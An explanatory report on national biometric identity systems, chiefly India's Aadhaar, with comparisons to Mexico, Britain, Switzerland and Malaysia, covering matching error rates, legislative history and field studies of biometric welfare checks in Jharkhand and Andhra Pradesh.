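# National biometric identity systems and their use, with AI, to control populations

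## What is a biometric identity system, and how does it work?

A biometric identity system is a register that links each person's name and basic details to measurements of the body, usually fingerprints, irises or the face. National systems aim to cover every resident. The largest is Aadhaar, which the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) has operated since 2010. About 1.34 billion people held a live Aadhaar number in March 2026, according to *Aadhaar is the world's largest biometric identity system* (2026), published by the Indian government's Press Information Bureau.

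Such registers are meant to solve ordinary administrative problems. Many poor people have no birth certificate or other document that a bank will accept, and a number linked to their fingerprints gives them legal proof of who they are. In India, a person with no documents can enrol on the word of an approved "introducer". Governments also expect to save money by removing invented and duplicate names from benefit rolls. The Pathways Commission's *Lessons from Aadhaar* (2019) cites a World Bank figure that biometric audits cut Nigeria's pension roll by 40%. That figure may overstate the number of false names, because pensioners too ill to attend an audit are also removed. Registers are also convenient, since a migrant worker far from home can open an account with a fingerprint instead of a folder of papers.

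Population control here means a state's ability to find, sort, watch and restrict the people under its rule, not the control of birth rates. A register that helps a ministry pay a widow her pension can also add to that ability. Following one person through the system is the easiest way to see how.

### One person's path through the system

A farm worker who applies for an Aadhaar number first goes through enrolment, when her details and biometrics are first captured. This takes a few minutes at a local centre. An operator types in her name, gender, address and date of birth (or her age, if she doesn't know the date), then captures ten fingerprints, both irises and a photograph of her face. Phone number and email are optional. UIDAI decided not to collect religion, caste or place of birth, according to its *Aadhaar Technology & Architecture* (2014). The operator signs the file with their own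 biometric, the software encrypts it, and the enrolment agency uploads it to UIDAI's data centres.

Software turns each image of a fingerprint, iris or face into a numerical summary called a template, then compares two templates to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the software reports a match. The system's owner sets the threshold to carry out a policy, according to *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Grother, 2026).

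Before UIDAI gives the farm worker a number, it has to establish that she does not already have one. It does this through deduplication, which means searching a new person's biometrics against those of everyone enrolled. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India* describes the procedure. Software compares names and other details first, then fingerprints and irises. Three vendors supply the matching engines. When one engine flags a likely duplicate, another checks it, and human reviewers look at the case before UIDAI rejects anybody. UIDAI (2012) reported that the engines made 100 trillion comparisons a day when about 100 million people were enrolled and a million applications were arriving daily.

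She then receives a unique identity number, which makes it possible to link separate records about her. An Aadhaar number has twelve random digits, so nobody can read her birthplace or age from it.

In the next step, called seeding, officials add her Aadhaar number to other databases, such as the ration list, the rural jobs scheme and her bank's customer file. UIDAI does not hold the numbers that identify her in those databases, such as her ration card number.

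Finally, she goes to collect her grain. She gives her number and puts a finger on a scanner, and the software compares her fingerprint with the one record she claims as hers. This check, called authentication, returns a yes or no. According to UIDAI, the central system records which agency authenticated her and when, but not what she was doing. The agency must keep its own log of the check for two years, then archive it for five more.

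### Checking a claim and searching for a name

Authentication is a one-to-one comparison. Identification is a one-to-many comparison, in which an operator searches a whole database to find out who an unknown person is. The two are technically similar, although lawmakers often treat them as different technologies. Most one-to-many face algorithms run a separate one-to-one comparison against every record, sort the scores and return those above a threshold, according to NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*. *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch, 2021) notes that a search can rarely skip records, because two captures of the same face or finger are almost never identical and biometric data have no natural order.

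A central store of templates built for authentication can usually be used for identification as well. Any system that deduplicates already has this capability, since deduplication is a one-to-many search. An operator could use it for investigations simply by submitting a fingerprint from a burglary instead of one from an applicant. The main barriers are laws and internal rules.

A biometric search needs a new image that is good enough and of the right kind. Aadhaar, for instance, checks for duplicate enrolments using fingerprints and irises, though its register also holds everyone's photograph and UIDAI now offers authentication by face. A search also needs a central collection of templates, which doesn't exist if each template is stored only on its owner's card or phone.

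At US airports, the Traveler Verification Service confirms travellers' identities by searching a database of existing images for a match to a live photo, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026). Police more often search for people on a watchlist, the set of people a face search or database query is meant to find. They compare everyone who passes a camera with that list.

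### Why errors grow with the database

Matching software can mistake two different people for the same person, which is a false match, or fail to recognise that two samples come from the same person, which is a false non-match. Raising the threshold for a match reduces false matches but produces more false non-matches.

Let *f* be the chance that a single comparison between two different people gives a false match. Now suppose that somebody who is not in the database has their biometrics searched against all *N* records in it. Each comparison carries a chance *f* of error, so the expected number of false matches is

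*N × f*.

The chance that one comparison goes right is 1 − *f*. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that all of them go right is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *N* times, and the chance of at least one false match is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

The two formulas give almost the same figure when *N × f* is far below 1, and a false match is practically certain when it is well above 1.

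Grother cites Apple's figure of about one in a million for the false match rate of Face ID, its phone-unlocking system. That is low enough for a phone, but Aadhaar needs a far lower rate for a country the size of India, so it combines fingerprints and irises. In *Biometric identification*, a study for the Centre for Internet and Society in Bangalore, Mathews worked backwards from a UIDAI test and estimated Aadhaar's false match rate, *f*, at 6.87 × 10⁻¹², or about one in 146 billion.

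| False match rate per comparison (*f*) | Search of 84 million records | Search of 1.34 billion records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million (phone face unlock) | 84 false matches expected; at least one is practically certain | 1,340 expected; at least one is practically certain |
| 6.87 × 10⁻¹² (estimate for Aadhaar) | 0.0006 expected; 0.058% chance of at least one | 0.0092 expected; 0.92% chance of at least one |

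At the Aadhaar estimate, roughly one new applicant in 110 would match a stranger. This figure is an extrapolation and could be too high. NIST found that a significant minority of algorithms do not follow the formula, and some keep the rate of false hits steady as the database grows. UIDAI can also tighten its thresholds, but it would then miss more real duplicates.

It is well established that searches become less accurate as a database grows. In *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (2019), one-to-one error stayed stable as the database grew, but the share of searches that ranked the right person first fell steadily with the logarithm of the database's size. According to research reviewed in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), a larger database is also more likely to contain a strong lookalike, which makes the result harder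 for a human to check.

Watchlists are much shorter than national registers, but searching them many times can still produce many false matches. If 100,000 people walk past a camera and software compares each of them with 1,000 wanted faces, at one false match per million comparisons, the police should expect about 100 false alarms.

A single *f* also hides differences between people. Face software is more likely to confuse people of the same sex or ethnic background, so members of a group that makes up much of the database are at higher risk of a false match. Drozdowski and colleagues tested this on about 13,000 people with an open-source face system. In one-to-one comparisons, false matches were almost four times as likely among women as among men. But when men made up 90% of the database, searches produced more false matches for men. The effect mainly concerns faces; NIST says researchers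 widely consider fingerprint and iris features to be free of it.

### Aadhaar's published error rates

UIDAI's most detailed figures are old. *Role of Biometric Technology in Aadhaar Enrollment*, from January 2012, gives rates for a database of 84 million records at the end of 2011. The system wrongly flagged 0.057% of new applicants as duplicates and missed 0.035% of real duplicates. Another 0.14% of people could not give usable biometrics. Slides by Nadhamuni, then UIDAI's head of technology, in *Measurement of Very Large Scale Biometric Systems* give the counts behind the first two rates. There were 2,309 wrong flags in 4 million searches and 11 misses in 32,000, so the rate of missed duplicates for the whole country is based on very few cases.

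At a million enrolments a day, 0.057% meant about 570 cases for human review. If the formula held up to 1.34 billion records, the same million applications would yield about 9,200. Mathews calculated that enrolling 1.2 billion people would produce about 4.9 million mistaken matches in total, which can be roughly checked against official figures. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India reported that by March 2019 UIDAI had issued 8.9 million numbers after manual deduplication, out of about 1.12 billion issued on the basis of biometrics. Manual review also covers problems other than false matches, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they are of the same order of magnitude.

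Missed duplicates were far more common than UIDAI had forecast. In 2012 it estimated that 0.5% of applications were duplicates and that "only a few thousand" (about 2,100 by its own rates) would go undetected once 1.2 billion people had enrolled. By November 2019 it had cancelled nearly 475,000 duplicate numbers, though that is well under 0.1% of all the numbers issued. UIDAI told the auditor that people with poor biometrics could receive more than one number. Young children may be another source of duplicates, since those under five enrol without fingerprints or iris scans.

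Matches also become less reliable as the database grows, so a match in a very large database is not proof of identity. Mathews estimates that about 6% of the matches found while enrolling the first 100 million people would be mistaken, compared with 61% for the last 100 million.

Authentication avoids this problem because it involves only one record, but it fails for other reasons. A shop scanner reads one or two fingers, whereas enrolment recorded all ten and both irises. Age and manual labour also wear fingerprints down, as a government reply in the records of the Parliament of India acknowledges. Between 2013 and early 2018, the share of biometric checks that matched ranged from 90.9% to 95.0% a year, according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Failure Rate of Biometric Authentication* (2018). For government services alone, the success rate fell from 96.4% in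 2013 to 88% in 2018, according to a UIDAI slide described in The Quint's *Aadhaar Authentication for Govt Services Fails 12% of Time*. These figures do not measure only false non-matches, because a check can also fail due to an impostor, a mistyped number or a badly placed finger, as the ministry pointed out. Still, the field results fell well short of the 98% accuracy for fingerprints and 99% for irises indicated by a 2012 pilot.

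### What the state gains

Once a system like this is running, the state has three assets that it did not have before.

A biometric identity system has a list of everyone. Older registers had gaps and duplicates, and an official needed a name to look anyone up. With a biometric register, a fingerprint or a face may be enough to find the name. The list also lasts, because people can't change their irises the way they can change their address. Woodruff, Drewry and colleagues (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems*, raise this issue with iris scans for food aid in refugee camps, where the scheme probably creates a biometric database of vulnerable people that nobody held before.

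A biometric identity system can give each person a number that links their records. If the same number appears on the ration list, the bank account and the tax file, a clerk can combine the three without comparing spellings and birth dates, then sort people by whatever the combined file shows. UIDAI, the agency that runs India's Aadhaar system, presented this as a benefit in a 2014 document that suggested using Aadhaar for a "state view of residents across schemes". The same document says that keeping records in separate databases makes them difficult to join. That difficulty lies in getting access to the databases, because the common number already shows which records belong to the same person.

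The system also checks people's identity at each service. In March 2026, more than 3,100 benefit schemes and 360 public services used Aadhaar checks, according to a minister's reply to parliament reported in Construction World's *UIDAI Strengthens Aadhaar Authentication And Infrastructure* (2026). UIDAI (2018) told agencies they could authenticate a person once, at registration, or every time the person draws a benefit. Checking every time creates a much longer record of where people have been and gives officials many more opportunities to turn someone away. The Press Information Bureau's *Comprehensive measures in place to protect the personal data* (2025) put the total number of checks to date at 160 billion. Three months later the total was 170 billion, an increase of roughly 110 million a day.

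None of the three requires a government to have intended to control anyone. The usual worry is function creep, the gradual use of a system for purposes other than its original one. Laws usually address this through purpose limitation, a rule that data collected for one stated purpose may not be used for another. UIDAI's designers relied on a similar rule, writing that any pooling of records across databases "should follow due course of law".

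## How have countries built these systems?

When UIDAI began enrolling people in 2010, India had no law governing Aadhaar. By the time Parliament passed one in 2016, nearly a billion people had Aadhaar numbers. Other governments have gone to their parliaments or voters first, and some have had to back down. The order matters because a government can drop a plan far more easily than a register that banks and ration shops already use.

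### India enrolled people before it had a law

Aadhaar grew out of a smaller project. In March 2006 India's information technology department approved a unique number for families below the poverty line, according to *The National Identification Authority of India Bill, 2010* (2011), a report on the first Aadhaar Bill by parliament's Standing Committee on Finance. The Registrar General was meanwhile building a separate National Population Register to support identity cards for citizens. A group of ministers tried to merge the two schemes, and in November 2008 it decided to create UIDAI by executive order and settle its legal status later. The order was issued in January 2009, and Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, became UIDAI's first chairman.

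By then the scheme covered every resident. The Planning Ministry told the committee that a single enrolment would save each department from collecting the same details again, and would create "links to more and more identity based databases". Linking records was therefore an early aim. UIDAI enrolled people through "registrars", mainly state governments and financial institutions, which also recorded people's ration card, job card and tax numbers for their own files at the same appointment.

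The ministry also assured the committee that Aadhaar was "not mandatory" and that its database was not linked to others. The second assurance covered only UIDAI's own database, but seeding creates the links in other agencies' databases.

Enrolment started in September 2010 without Parliament's approval, as The Hindu reported, and the government introduced a Bill three months later. The Law Ministry argued that the constitution lets the executive act in any area where Parliament could legislate but has not. The Attorney General added that Parliament could end the scheme if it disliked it. Usha Ramanathan, a legal researcher, told the committee that this misread the constitution. She said the rule limits how far executive power can extend, and does not let ministers infringe people's rights without a statute.

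The committee rejected the Bill in December 2011. It called enrolling people while the Bill was pending "unethical and violative of Parliament's prerogatives". It found that nobody had done a full feasibility study, that the technology was untested on such a scale, and that India needed a data protection law first. It also reported a fear that people without a number would one day lose services, including food.

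Besides raising privacy concerns, the committee objected that illegal immigrants could get numbers, and suggested moving UIDAI's data to the National Population Register, where registration was compulsory. Four members dissented. One, Prem Das Rai, had worked on social inclusion in India's north-east and thought that linking people to a number would be "transformational" in giving them access to their rights.

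Committee reports do not bind the government, and enrolment continued. A minister told the Lok Sabha, India's lower house, that UIDAI had issued 138 million numbers by 7 March 2012 and that the committee's observations were still under consideration.

The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) had opposed the 2010 Bill, and one of its leaders, Yashwant Sinha, had chaired the committee. After winning the 2014 election, the party kept Aadhaar. In March 2016 it introduced a new Bill as a money bill, a type reserved for matters such as taxes and public spending. The upper house can recommend changes to a money bill but cannot insist on them, and no committee examines the bill, according to Governance Now's *Money bill is latest in Modi's governance model*. The opposition said the government was avoiding the upper house because it lacked a majority there. Finance minister Arun Jaitley replied that the Bill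 dealt with subsidies and public money, as PRS Legislative Research's *UPA vs NDA* recounts.

India's Parliament took 13 days to pass the Aadhaar Bill in 2016. The lower house passed it on 11 March. On 16 March the upper house debated it for almost five hours and proposed amendments, which the lower house rejected the same evening, according to SFLC.in's *How Parliament Debated the Aadhaar Bill, 2016*. One amendment concerned people's right to have their Aadhaar data deleted, according to The Wire's *Three Rajya Sabha Amendments That Will Shape the Aadhaar Debate*. Members also wanted to make Aadhaar voluntary, replace "national security" with "public safety or public emergency" as the ground for disclosing data, and remove the clause on private companies' use of Aadhaar, PRS Legislative Research reported.

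In *Why the Lok Sabha did not adopt amendments to the Aadhaar Bill*, Jaitley argued that the private-use clause merely left other laws in place. He wrote that deleting it would override future laws, and that the Bill would then no longer be a money bill. By that reasoning, the government's choice of procedure also limited the safeguards Parliament could add. The Supreme Court later accepted the Bill's classification as a money bill.

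The Centre for Internet and Society (2016) argued that the new Bill had addressed none of the committee's concerns. This is a slight overstatement, since the new law did require 182 days' residence in the year before applying. But India did not pass a general data protection law until 2023.

Aadhaar gradually became hard to refuse as more Indian services began to use it. By September 2011 the Reserve Bank of India had accepted it as proof of identity for any bank account. Section 7 of the 2016 Aadhaar Act let governments demand it for benefits paid from central funds, and thousands of benefit schemes now use it. The Act sets no penalty for refusing a number, but a family that relies on subsidised grain has little choice.

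### Lenders, vendors and the development case

India financed Aadhaar from its own budget, and by late 2011 had approved about 120 billion rupees for it. Many poorer governments borrow the money. In 2014 the World Bank set up Identification for Development (ID4D), a programme that advises governments on identity systems and supports the Bank's lending for them. In Nigeria, for example, the Bank joined French and European public lenders in a $430 million package.

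Free software has also spread the model. The Modular Open Source Identity Platform (MOSIP), which began at an institute in Bangalore in 2018, offers governments open-source code for enrolling and authenticating people. It is meant to keep countries from depending on one company's product. The Philippines, Morocco and Ethiopia have used it. Governments that adopt MOSIP still have to buy scanners and biometric matching software, so vendors keep a large role.

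Supporters argue that development depends on legal identity. The United Nations set a goal of providing it to everyone by 2030, and the World Bank has estimated that roughly 850 million people lack official identification. India's Planning Ministry argued that a single identity number would give migrants "mobility of identity".

Governments also hope to save money. In September 2025, the UK government's announcement of its own digital ID, *New digital ID scheme to be rolled out across UK*, credited India's system with saving about $10 billion a year by reducing welfare fraud and leakage. It did not explain how the figure was calculated.

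As a development tool, a new ID number helps most where people are excluded from benefits because they lack identity documents. Reetika Khera, an economist who gave evidence to the Indian committee, said that many poor households missed out on cheap grain because the central government capped the number of people who could qualify. Biometric identification does not help families excluded by such a cap.

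Some critics doubt that development is the main motive. *The problem with digital-IDs* (Roberts, 2026) draws on research in ten African countries and argues that demand comes most often from foreign technology companies, police and intelligence agencies. The article names no companies or contracts, and its claim fits India poorly, since India's own ministries started the scheme there. Vendors gained a large role once the scheme was under way. UIDAI used private firms for enrolment, and the consultancy Ernst & Young delivered the detailed project report in April 2011, seven months after enrolment began. The Indian committee feared that the scheme would come to depend on such firms.

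### Mexico added biometrics to a number everyone had

Mexico chose to add biometrics to an existing population code, the CURP, so it did not need to persuade people to take a new number. The CURP dates from 1996, and people already use it for taxes, schools and passports. On 31 March 2025, President Claudia Sheinbaum sent Congress a reform to add fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph. It took effect on 17 July.

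Mexico's government justified the register mainly as a way to help find missing people, of whom the country has more than 100,000, so Congress changed the law on forced disappearance as well as the population law. A biometric register could help investigators identify the body of someone who had enrolled before disappearing, but Mexico News Daily's *What is Mexico's new biometric CURP and is it obligatory?* points out that it could not help find those already missing. Some families of the missing opposed the reform. Search groups protested with the slogan "Spying is not searching", and one woman whose husband disappeared in 2011 said the new laws would put searchers at greater risk by revealing where they were and what they bought.

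The reform does much more than help find missing people. It creates a single identity platform connected to other state databases, and gives access to bodies including the National Intelligence Centre and the National Guard, according to Biometric Update's *Mexico makes biometric identifier mandatory for all citizens*. Officials can look at people's data without telling them. Sheinbaum answered fears of surveillance by saying that only a judge can approve a wiretap, but this does not address the main objection, which is about database searches.

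The government and the law also differ on whether the document is compulsory. According to the law firm CCN (2025), the reform describes it as an obligatory national identity document. A companion law published by the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados (2025), defines the CURP as people's "single source of identity". Sheinbaum said the government could not force anyone to get the biometric version. Both positions can hold if services require the document. El Cronista's *La CURP biométrica será obligatoria* reported that it was not compulsory, but that people without it could face difficulty or delay with health care, digital banking and government paperwork.

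The rollout has been slower than planned. The decree allowed 90 days to create the platform, but the interior ministry did not publish the guidelines for developing and running it until 27 November 2025, as Universidad Iberoamericana's *Lineamientos Plataforma Única de Identidad* (2025) shows. Rules for modernising the state civil registries, which supply much of the underlying data, followed in February 2026, according to IDC Online's *CURP Biométrica* (2026). A court has also suspended the requirement to provide biometrics in some cases.

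### Britain cancelled two schemes

Britain issued paper identity cards in 1939 for national service, security and rationing. It abolished them in 1952, partly because officials were using them for general purposes such as law enforcement, according to the Institute for Government's *Digital ID cards*. Function creep, the use of a system beyond its original purposes, therefore predates biometric identity systems by decades.

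Tony Blair's government revived the idea of a national identity card in 2002, when it proposed a voluntary "entitlement card", but by 2004 the scheme's aims included combating illegal working, terrorism and identity fraud. The UK Parliament's *Identity Cards Act 2006* (2006) provided for a National Identity Register and let officials take applicants' fingerprints. The Register could record a person's present and past addresses, and each time anyone had received information from their entry.

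Making everyone register would have needed another Act. But ministers could, with Parliament's approval, "designate" an official document, and anyone applying for it would then have to join the Register. Passports were the obvious candidate. According to LCCSA's *Identity Cards Bill Receives Royal Assent*, passport applicants could refuse the card until January 2010, but their details would still go on the Register. Staying off the Register, which was described as voluntary, would therefore have meant giving up foreign travel.

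The scheme never got that far. By launch it had shrunk to an optional £30 card, as Ross, a journalist at The Independent, recalled. Britain had issued fewer than 15,000 cards when a Conservative and Liberal Democrat coalition took office in May 2010. That December, Parliament repealed the Act through the *Identity Documents Act 2010*, which cancelled the cards after one month and ordered ministers to destroy all the information in the Register within two months.

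Both parties in the coalition that scrapped Blair's ID cards had promised to do so in their manifestos, and both called the cards intrusive as well as expensive. Principle may therefore also have played a part in the scheme's collapse, which Bangor University's *Blair's ID cards failed in the 2000s* (2025) attributes to cost and a change of government instead.

In September 2025, Keir Starmer's government announced a different kind of scheme, a digital credential on people's phones with a photograph but no fingerprints. It would be compulsory for proving the right to work by 2029. Ministers said this would deter illegal migration, but employers already had to check workers' status. As Dunlop and Rutter observed in *Andy Burnham's ID card surprise is very unsurprising*, the government never explained why employers who ignored paper documents would start checking digital ones. The plan had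 not been in Labour's manifesto and had no budget.

Nearly three million people signed a petition against the UK government's digital ID plan. In January 2026 the government partly gave way. Workers would still have to undergo a digital check, but they could use proof other than the new ID, such as an eVisa or the chip in a passport, according to Full Fact's *Digital ID* (2026). Headlines about the end of "mandatory digital ID" therefore overstated the change. By March ministers were consulting on a voluntary ID, which they now presented mainly as a way to access public services. Global Government Forum's *MPs urge UK government to rebuild trust following digital ID launch 'fiasco'* reported that in May the Home Affairs Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, concluded that the original announcement had been "rushed, poorly thought through".

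Andy Burnham, once the junior minister responsible for Blair's identity cards, dropped the digital ID scheme when he became prime minister in July 2026. A spokesperson said the resources would go to priorities such as the cost of living (Bruce, 2026, *Next UK prime minister Andy Burnham drops digital ID scheme*). Official forecasters had put the cost at about £1.8 billion over three years, but little of that had been spent because technical work had not begun.

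### Switzerland asked its voters

Swiss voters have decided on a national electronic ID twice. In March 2021 about 64% of them rejected a law under which private companies would have issued it. The government then proposed an optional ID that the state would issue and that would let holders reveal only the details they chose. Parliament approved the new law at the end of 2024, and opponents forced another referendum.

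In September 2025 the new version won with 50.39% of the vote. The Federal Democratic Union, a small conservative party, asked the courts to annul the result, partly because the telecoms company Swisscom had given 30,000 francs to the yes campaign. Three of five Supreme Court judges rejected the challenge, finding that it came too late and that the alleged irregularities were not serious enough to have changed the outcome, according to Biometric Update's *Switzerland Supreme Court says digital ID plan should go ahead*. Criticism continued after the vote, and the government postponed the launch to December 2026 to settle technical and legal questions.

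### Malaysia's optional ID is getting harder to avoid

Malaysians carry a compulsory identity card. MyDigital ID, a newer online login, is officially optional. When only about 10% of adults had registered, the government considered requiring it by law, and the head of the national cybersecurity agency publicly objected, according to Biometric Update's *National Cybersecurity Chief*.

Ministers have since tried to get people to register by making services require MyDigital ID. In August 2025 the government said it would become the only login for most users of its online driving licence and police fines services, according to Business Today's *MyDigital ID To Become Mandatory For Key Govt Services* (2025). That December the digital minister said that registering a marriage, getting a death certificate and renewing a passport would soon require it too, while repeating that it was not compulsory.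 MyDigital ID had 6.36 million users by then and was gaining about 50,000 a day, according to The Star's *Prepare for MyDigital ID integration* (2025). In February 2026 the telecoms regulator resisted phone companies' requests for other ways to register prepaid SIM cards, according to Zaidi's *Prepaid SIM registrations must adhere to MyDigital ID standards* (2026).

### Why some schemes stopped and others did not

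The number of people enrolled at the moment of decision varied enormously.

| Decision | Already enrolled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Britain repeals its 2006 Act, December 2010 | Fewer than 15,000 cardholders | Cards cancelled, Register destroyed |
| Indian committee rejects the Bill, December 2011 | About 84 million people | Enrolment continues |
| India passes the Aadhaar Act, March 2016 | Nearly 1 billion people | Scheme gains a legal basis |
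| Mexico's reform takes effect, July 2025 | Pilot users, but everyone has the number | Rollout begins |
| Swiss referendum, September 2025 | Pilot users | Narrow approval, later launch |
| Britain drops digital ID, July 2026 | Nobody | Scheme ends before technical work starts |

India and Britain make the most useful comparison, because in both countries a party that had opposed the legislation later won power. The British coalition scrapped its scheme when there were only a few thousand cardholders to notify. The BJP inherited a scheme that had already enrolled hundreds of millions of people and could be used to pay benefits, and it expanded it.

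The difference was only partly due to numbers. The British parties had campaigned to abolish the cards, whereas Sinha's committee had largely wanted a different register, limited to citizens. Without the cards, Britons could still use passports and driving licences, but ending Aadhaar would have left many poor Indians with no document that a bank would accept.

Passing a law first doesn't guarantee people a real chance to refuse either. Mexico's Congress legislated before mass enrolment, but it did so quickly, and the number was already part of daily life. The Swiss government, by contrast, had to win a vote before anybody depended on its ID, and it replaced private issuers with the state because it lost the first vote. In Britain in 2025, the petition and the parliamentary inquiry came while the scheme was still a proposal, so ministers could back down without cutting anyone off from a service.

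Britain abolished its identity cards in 2010, but foreign nationals from outside the European Economic Area had to keep theirs, according to the UK Parliament's summary of the repeal.

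## What happens when welfare depends on a biometric match?

A person entitled to food or a pension can lose it at five points in a biometric identity system, and only one of them involves a scanner failing to recognise a finger or face.

Some people cannot enrol. Gudiya Kumari, who uses a wheelchair and lives in the Indian state of Rajasthan, has had no disability pension since 2022 because she cannot get an Aadhaar number, according to the Pulitzer Center's *No Match* (2026). Others have a number that nobody has linked to the ration list, so the software has nothing to check them against. Others fail the match at the scanner. The network can also fail. Old people in Kacheri, Uganda, waited up to eight hours for a cash grant in October 2026, partly because the bank's connection was unstable, according to allAfrica's *Kotido Sage Elders Frustrated By Hours of Delayed Payments* (2026). Officials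 can also delete a name from the list. Sangri Devi, a visually impaired woman in Rajasthan, stopped receiving her pension in 2022 because government records listed her as dead, according to a report carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

Government records usually show only that somebody did not collect a benefit. To find out why, researchers have to ask the beneficiaries, and the largest study to do so took place in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India.

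### The Jharkhand experiment

India's Public Distribution System sells rice and wheat through local ration shops at 80–90% below the market price. Each person on a ration card is entitled to 5 kg a month. The low price gives the dealers who run the shops an incentive to sell the grain on the open market instead. By one estimate, 44% of Jharkhand's ration grain did not reach cardholders in 2011–12.

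In August 2016 the state began giving dealers machines that read fingerprints. To buy grain, a family now needed at least one member whose Aadhaar number was linked to the ration card, and that person had to scan a finger at each purchase. After three failed scans, the machine could text a one-time password to the person's phone. Dealers had no effective way to override the machine for a family with no linked number.

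For *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar worked with the state to randomise the order of the rollout across 132 sub-districts. The first 87 received the machines early and the other 45 later. The economists also followed a panel of 3,840 households through four rounds of interviews. Because the order was random, they could attribute differences between the two groups to the machines.

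They measured what a household gained from the shop in a month by taking the quantity *Q* of each commodity it received, multiplying by the discount, and adding up the results:

value received = sum of *Q* × (market price − ration price).

Official delivery records gave the value of what the government sent to the shops. *Leakage* is the value sent minus the value households received. In the areas still waiting for machines, the government sent goods worth 579 rupees per ration card each month and households received 463 rupees' worth, so leakage was 116 rupees, or 20% of the value sent. *Exclusion* here is the share of households that received nothing in a given month.

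Most of that leakage came from the 15% of households that got nothing in a given month. The survey team found and interviewed 97% of the households in its sample, so at most 3% were "ghosts", people invented to claim grain, although officials tended to assume that the cards of households that got nothing belonged to ghosts. Jharkhand therefore had few of the invented people that a fingerprint check is good at removing. Among the households that never collected, only 1% said they hadn't needed the grain.

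On average, the checks alone did not significantly change leakage or the value households received, and the researchers could rule out a fall in leakage of more than 1.7% of the value sent. This is unsurprising, because the state was still sending every shop its full quota. But the machines raised a household's cost of collecting grain, in fares and lost time, from about 41 rupees a month to about 48, partly because wasted trips to the shop doubled.

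The harm fell mainly on the 23% of households whose cards had no Aadhaar number at the start. These households were poorer and less educated than the rest. They lost rice and wheat worth 49 rupees a month, and their chance of receiving nothing rose by 10 percentage points. Across all households the rise was 2.4 points, or nearly 300,000 people when scaled up to the 17 districts the sample represents. That total is rough because the 2.4-point estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Weak phone signal, which some critics had expected to be the main problem, made no measurable difference.

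### When the state cut deliveries

In July 2017 the state began "reconciliation", subtracting any grain that the new records showed as unsold from a shop's next delivery. It counted back to the day each shop got its machine, so the dealers who got machines first had to account for about eleven months of grain, and the others for two. Many dealers had probably already sold some of the grain that was recorded as unsold.

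| | Machines for about 11 months | Machines for about 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Undistributed grain on record, average shop | 7,715 kg | 3,346 kg |
| Fall in value of grain sent, first month | 37% | 19% |
| Share of that fall borne by households, first month | 34% | 22% |
| Same share, averaged over four months | 49% | 34% |
| Rise in share of households receiving nothing, first month | 13 points | 4.3 points |

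Reconciliation began everywhere at once, so the estimate of its overall effect does not come from a randomised comparison. The researchers compared each group with its own earlier trend. As a check, they looked at sugar, salt and kerosene, which the state did not reconcile, and found no similar drop. The difference between the two columns is stronger evidence, because random assignment determined which shops had the longer records.

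Leakage fell, but dealers passed much of their loss on to customers. The researchers estimate that 1.2 to 1.7 million more people than usual got nothing in July 2017. Including those shut out by the fingerprint checks, between 1.5 and 2 million people lost their grain at some point. The policy was so unpopular that the state suspended it after four months.

Households also reported receiving less grain than they had signed for with their fingerprints. A fingerprint can prove who came to the shop, but not how much grain they took home. Households had some reason to sign for the full amount, because the more they acknowledged one month, the more grain the dealer would have available to distribute the next.

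### Better results in Andhra Pradesh

The same economists had already run a similar trial in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh, with much better results. For *Building State Capacity* (2014), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar randomised the rollout of biometric smartcards across 158 sub-districts with about 19 million people. The state used the cards to pay pensions and wages from the rural jobs scheme, through locally hired bank staff in each village.

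Leakage from the jobs scheme fell by 10.8 percentage points, or about a third. Workers got their wages ten days sooner and spent 21 fewer minutes collecting each payment. More households found work on the scheme, apparently because officials could no longer claim wages for people who hadn't worked, so they had to give out real work. The time workers saved was worth $4.3 million, slightly more than the system cost to run. About nine in ten recipients who had used the new system preferred it to the old one.

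Andhra Pradesh kept paying the kind of people who lost their grain in Jharkhand, because officials could pay by hand anyone who had no card or could not authenticate. Two years into the rollout in Andhra Pradesh, only about half of payments went through the smartcard system. In Jharkhand, over 90% of households in the first areas covered said their ration shop was using the biometric machine within six months.

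Manual overrides may not explain the whole difference. Fraud in the jobs scheme often involved claims in the names of people who had not worked, which a biometric check can catch, whereas Jharkhand's dealers were mostly taking grain meant for real families. Andhra Pradesh also let recipients keep what it recovered from corrupt officials, while Jharkhand cut its deliveries. Some of the gains had little to do with biometrics. In the villages that switched, payments sped up just as much for people without cards, probably because they no longer had to travel to collect their money.

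### A dispute over what Jharkhand gained

Jean Drèze, Reetika Khera and Anmol Somanchi helped survey 890 Jharkhand households in June 2017 and, with a fourth colleague, described the fingerprint checks as "pain without gain". In September 2020, on the policy website Ideas for India, they welcomed the experiment as confirmation of that view. But they objected that Muralidharan and his colleagues had presented it to the public as experimental evidence that Aadhaar had reduced leakage.

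They pointed out that the experiment showed no such reduction. Leakage fell only under reconciliation, which collapsed within four months, and by the fourth month leakage was above its earlier trend. In their view, the state had briefly recovered old losses, and dealers and cardholders had borne the cost about equally. They added that reconciliation needs complete sales records but not Aadhaar, and that smartcards could supply those records more reliably.

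Muralidharan and his co-authors conceded that they should have made clear which results were experimental, but they defended the finding itself. They argued that nobody had offered another reason why leakage would drop suddenly in July 2017, and only for the goods being reconciled, and drop further where shops had longer records. Dealers in the areas with early machines also expected the bribe for a shop licence to fall by 72%, which suggests that they expected to have less grain to steal. The economists estimated that if the state had ignored dealers' old stocks when it began reconciling, leakage would have fallen by 13.4% of the value sent without hurting households. They blamed the damage more on the state's decision to put savings first than on the technology.

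In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze, Khera and Somanchi (2020) replied that they mainly doubted whether anyone had shown a *sustained* fall in corruption. They also thought Jharkhand's government was unlikely to treat cardholders better next time.

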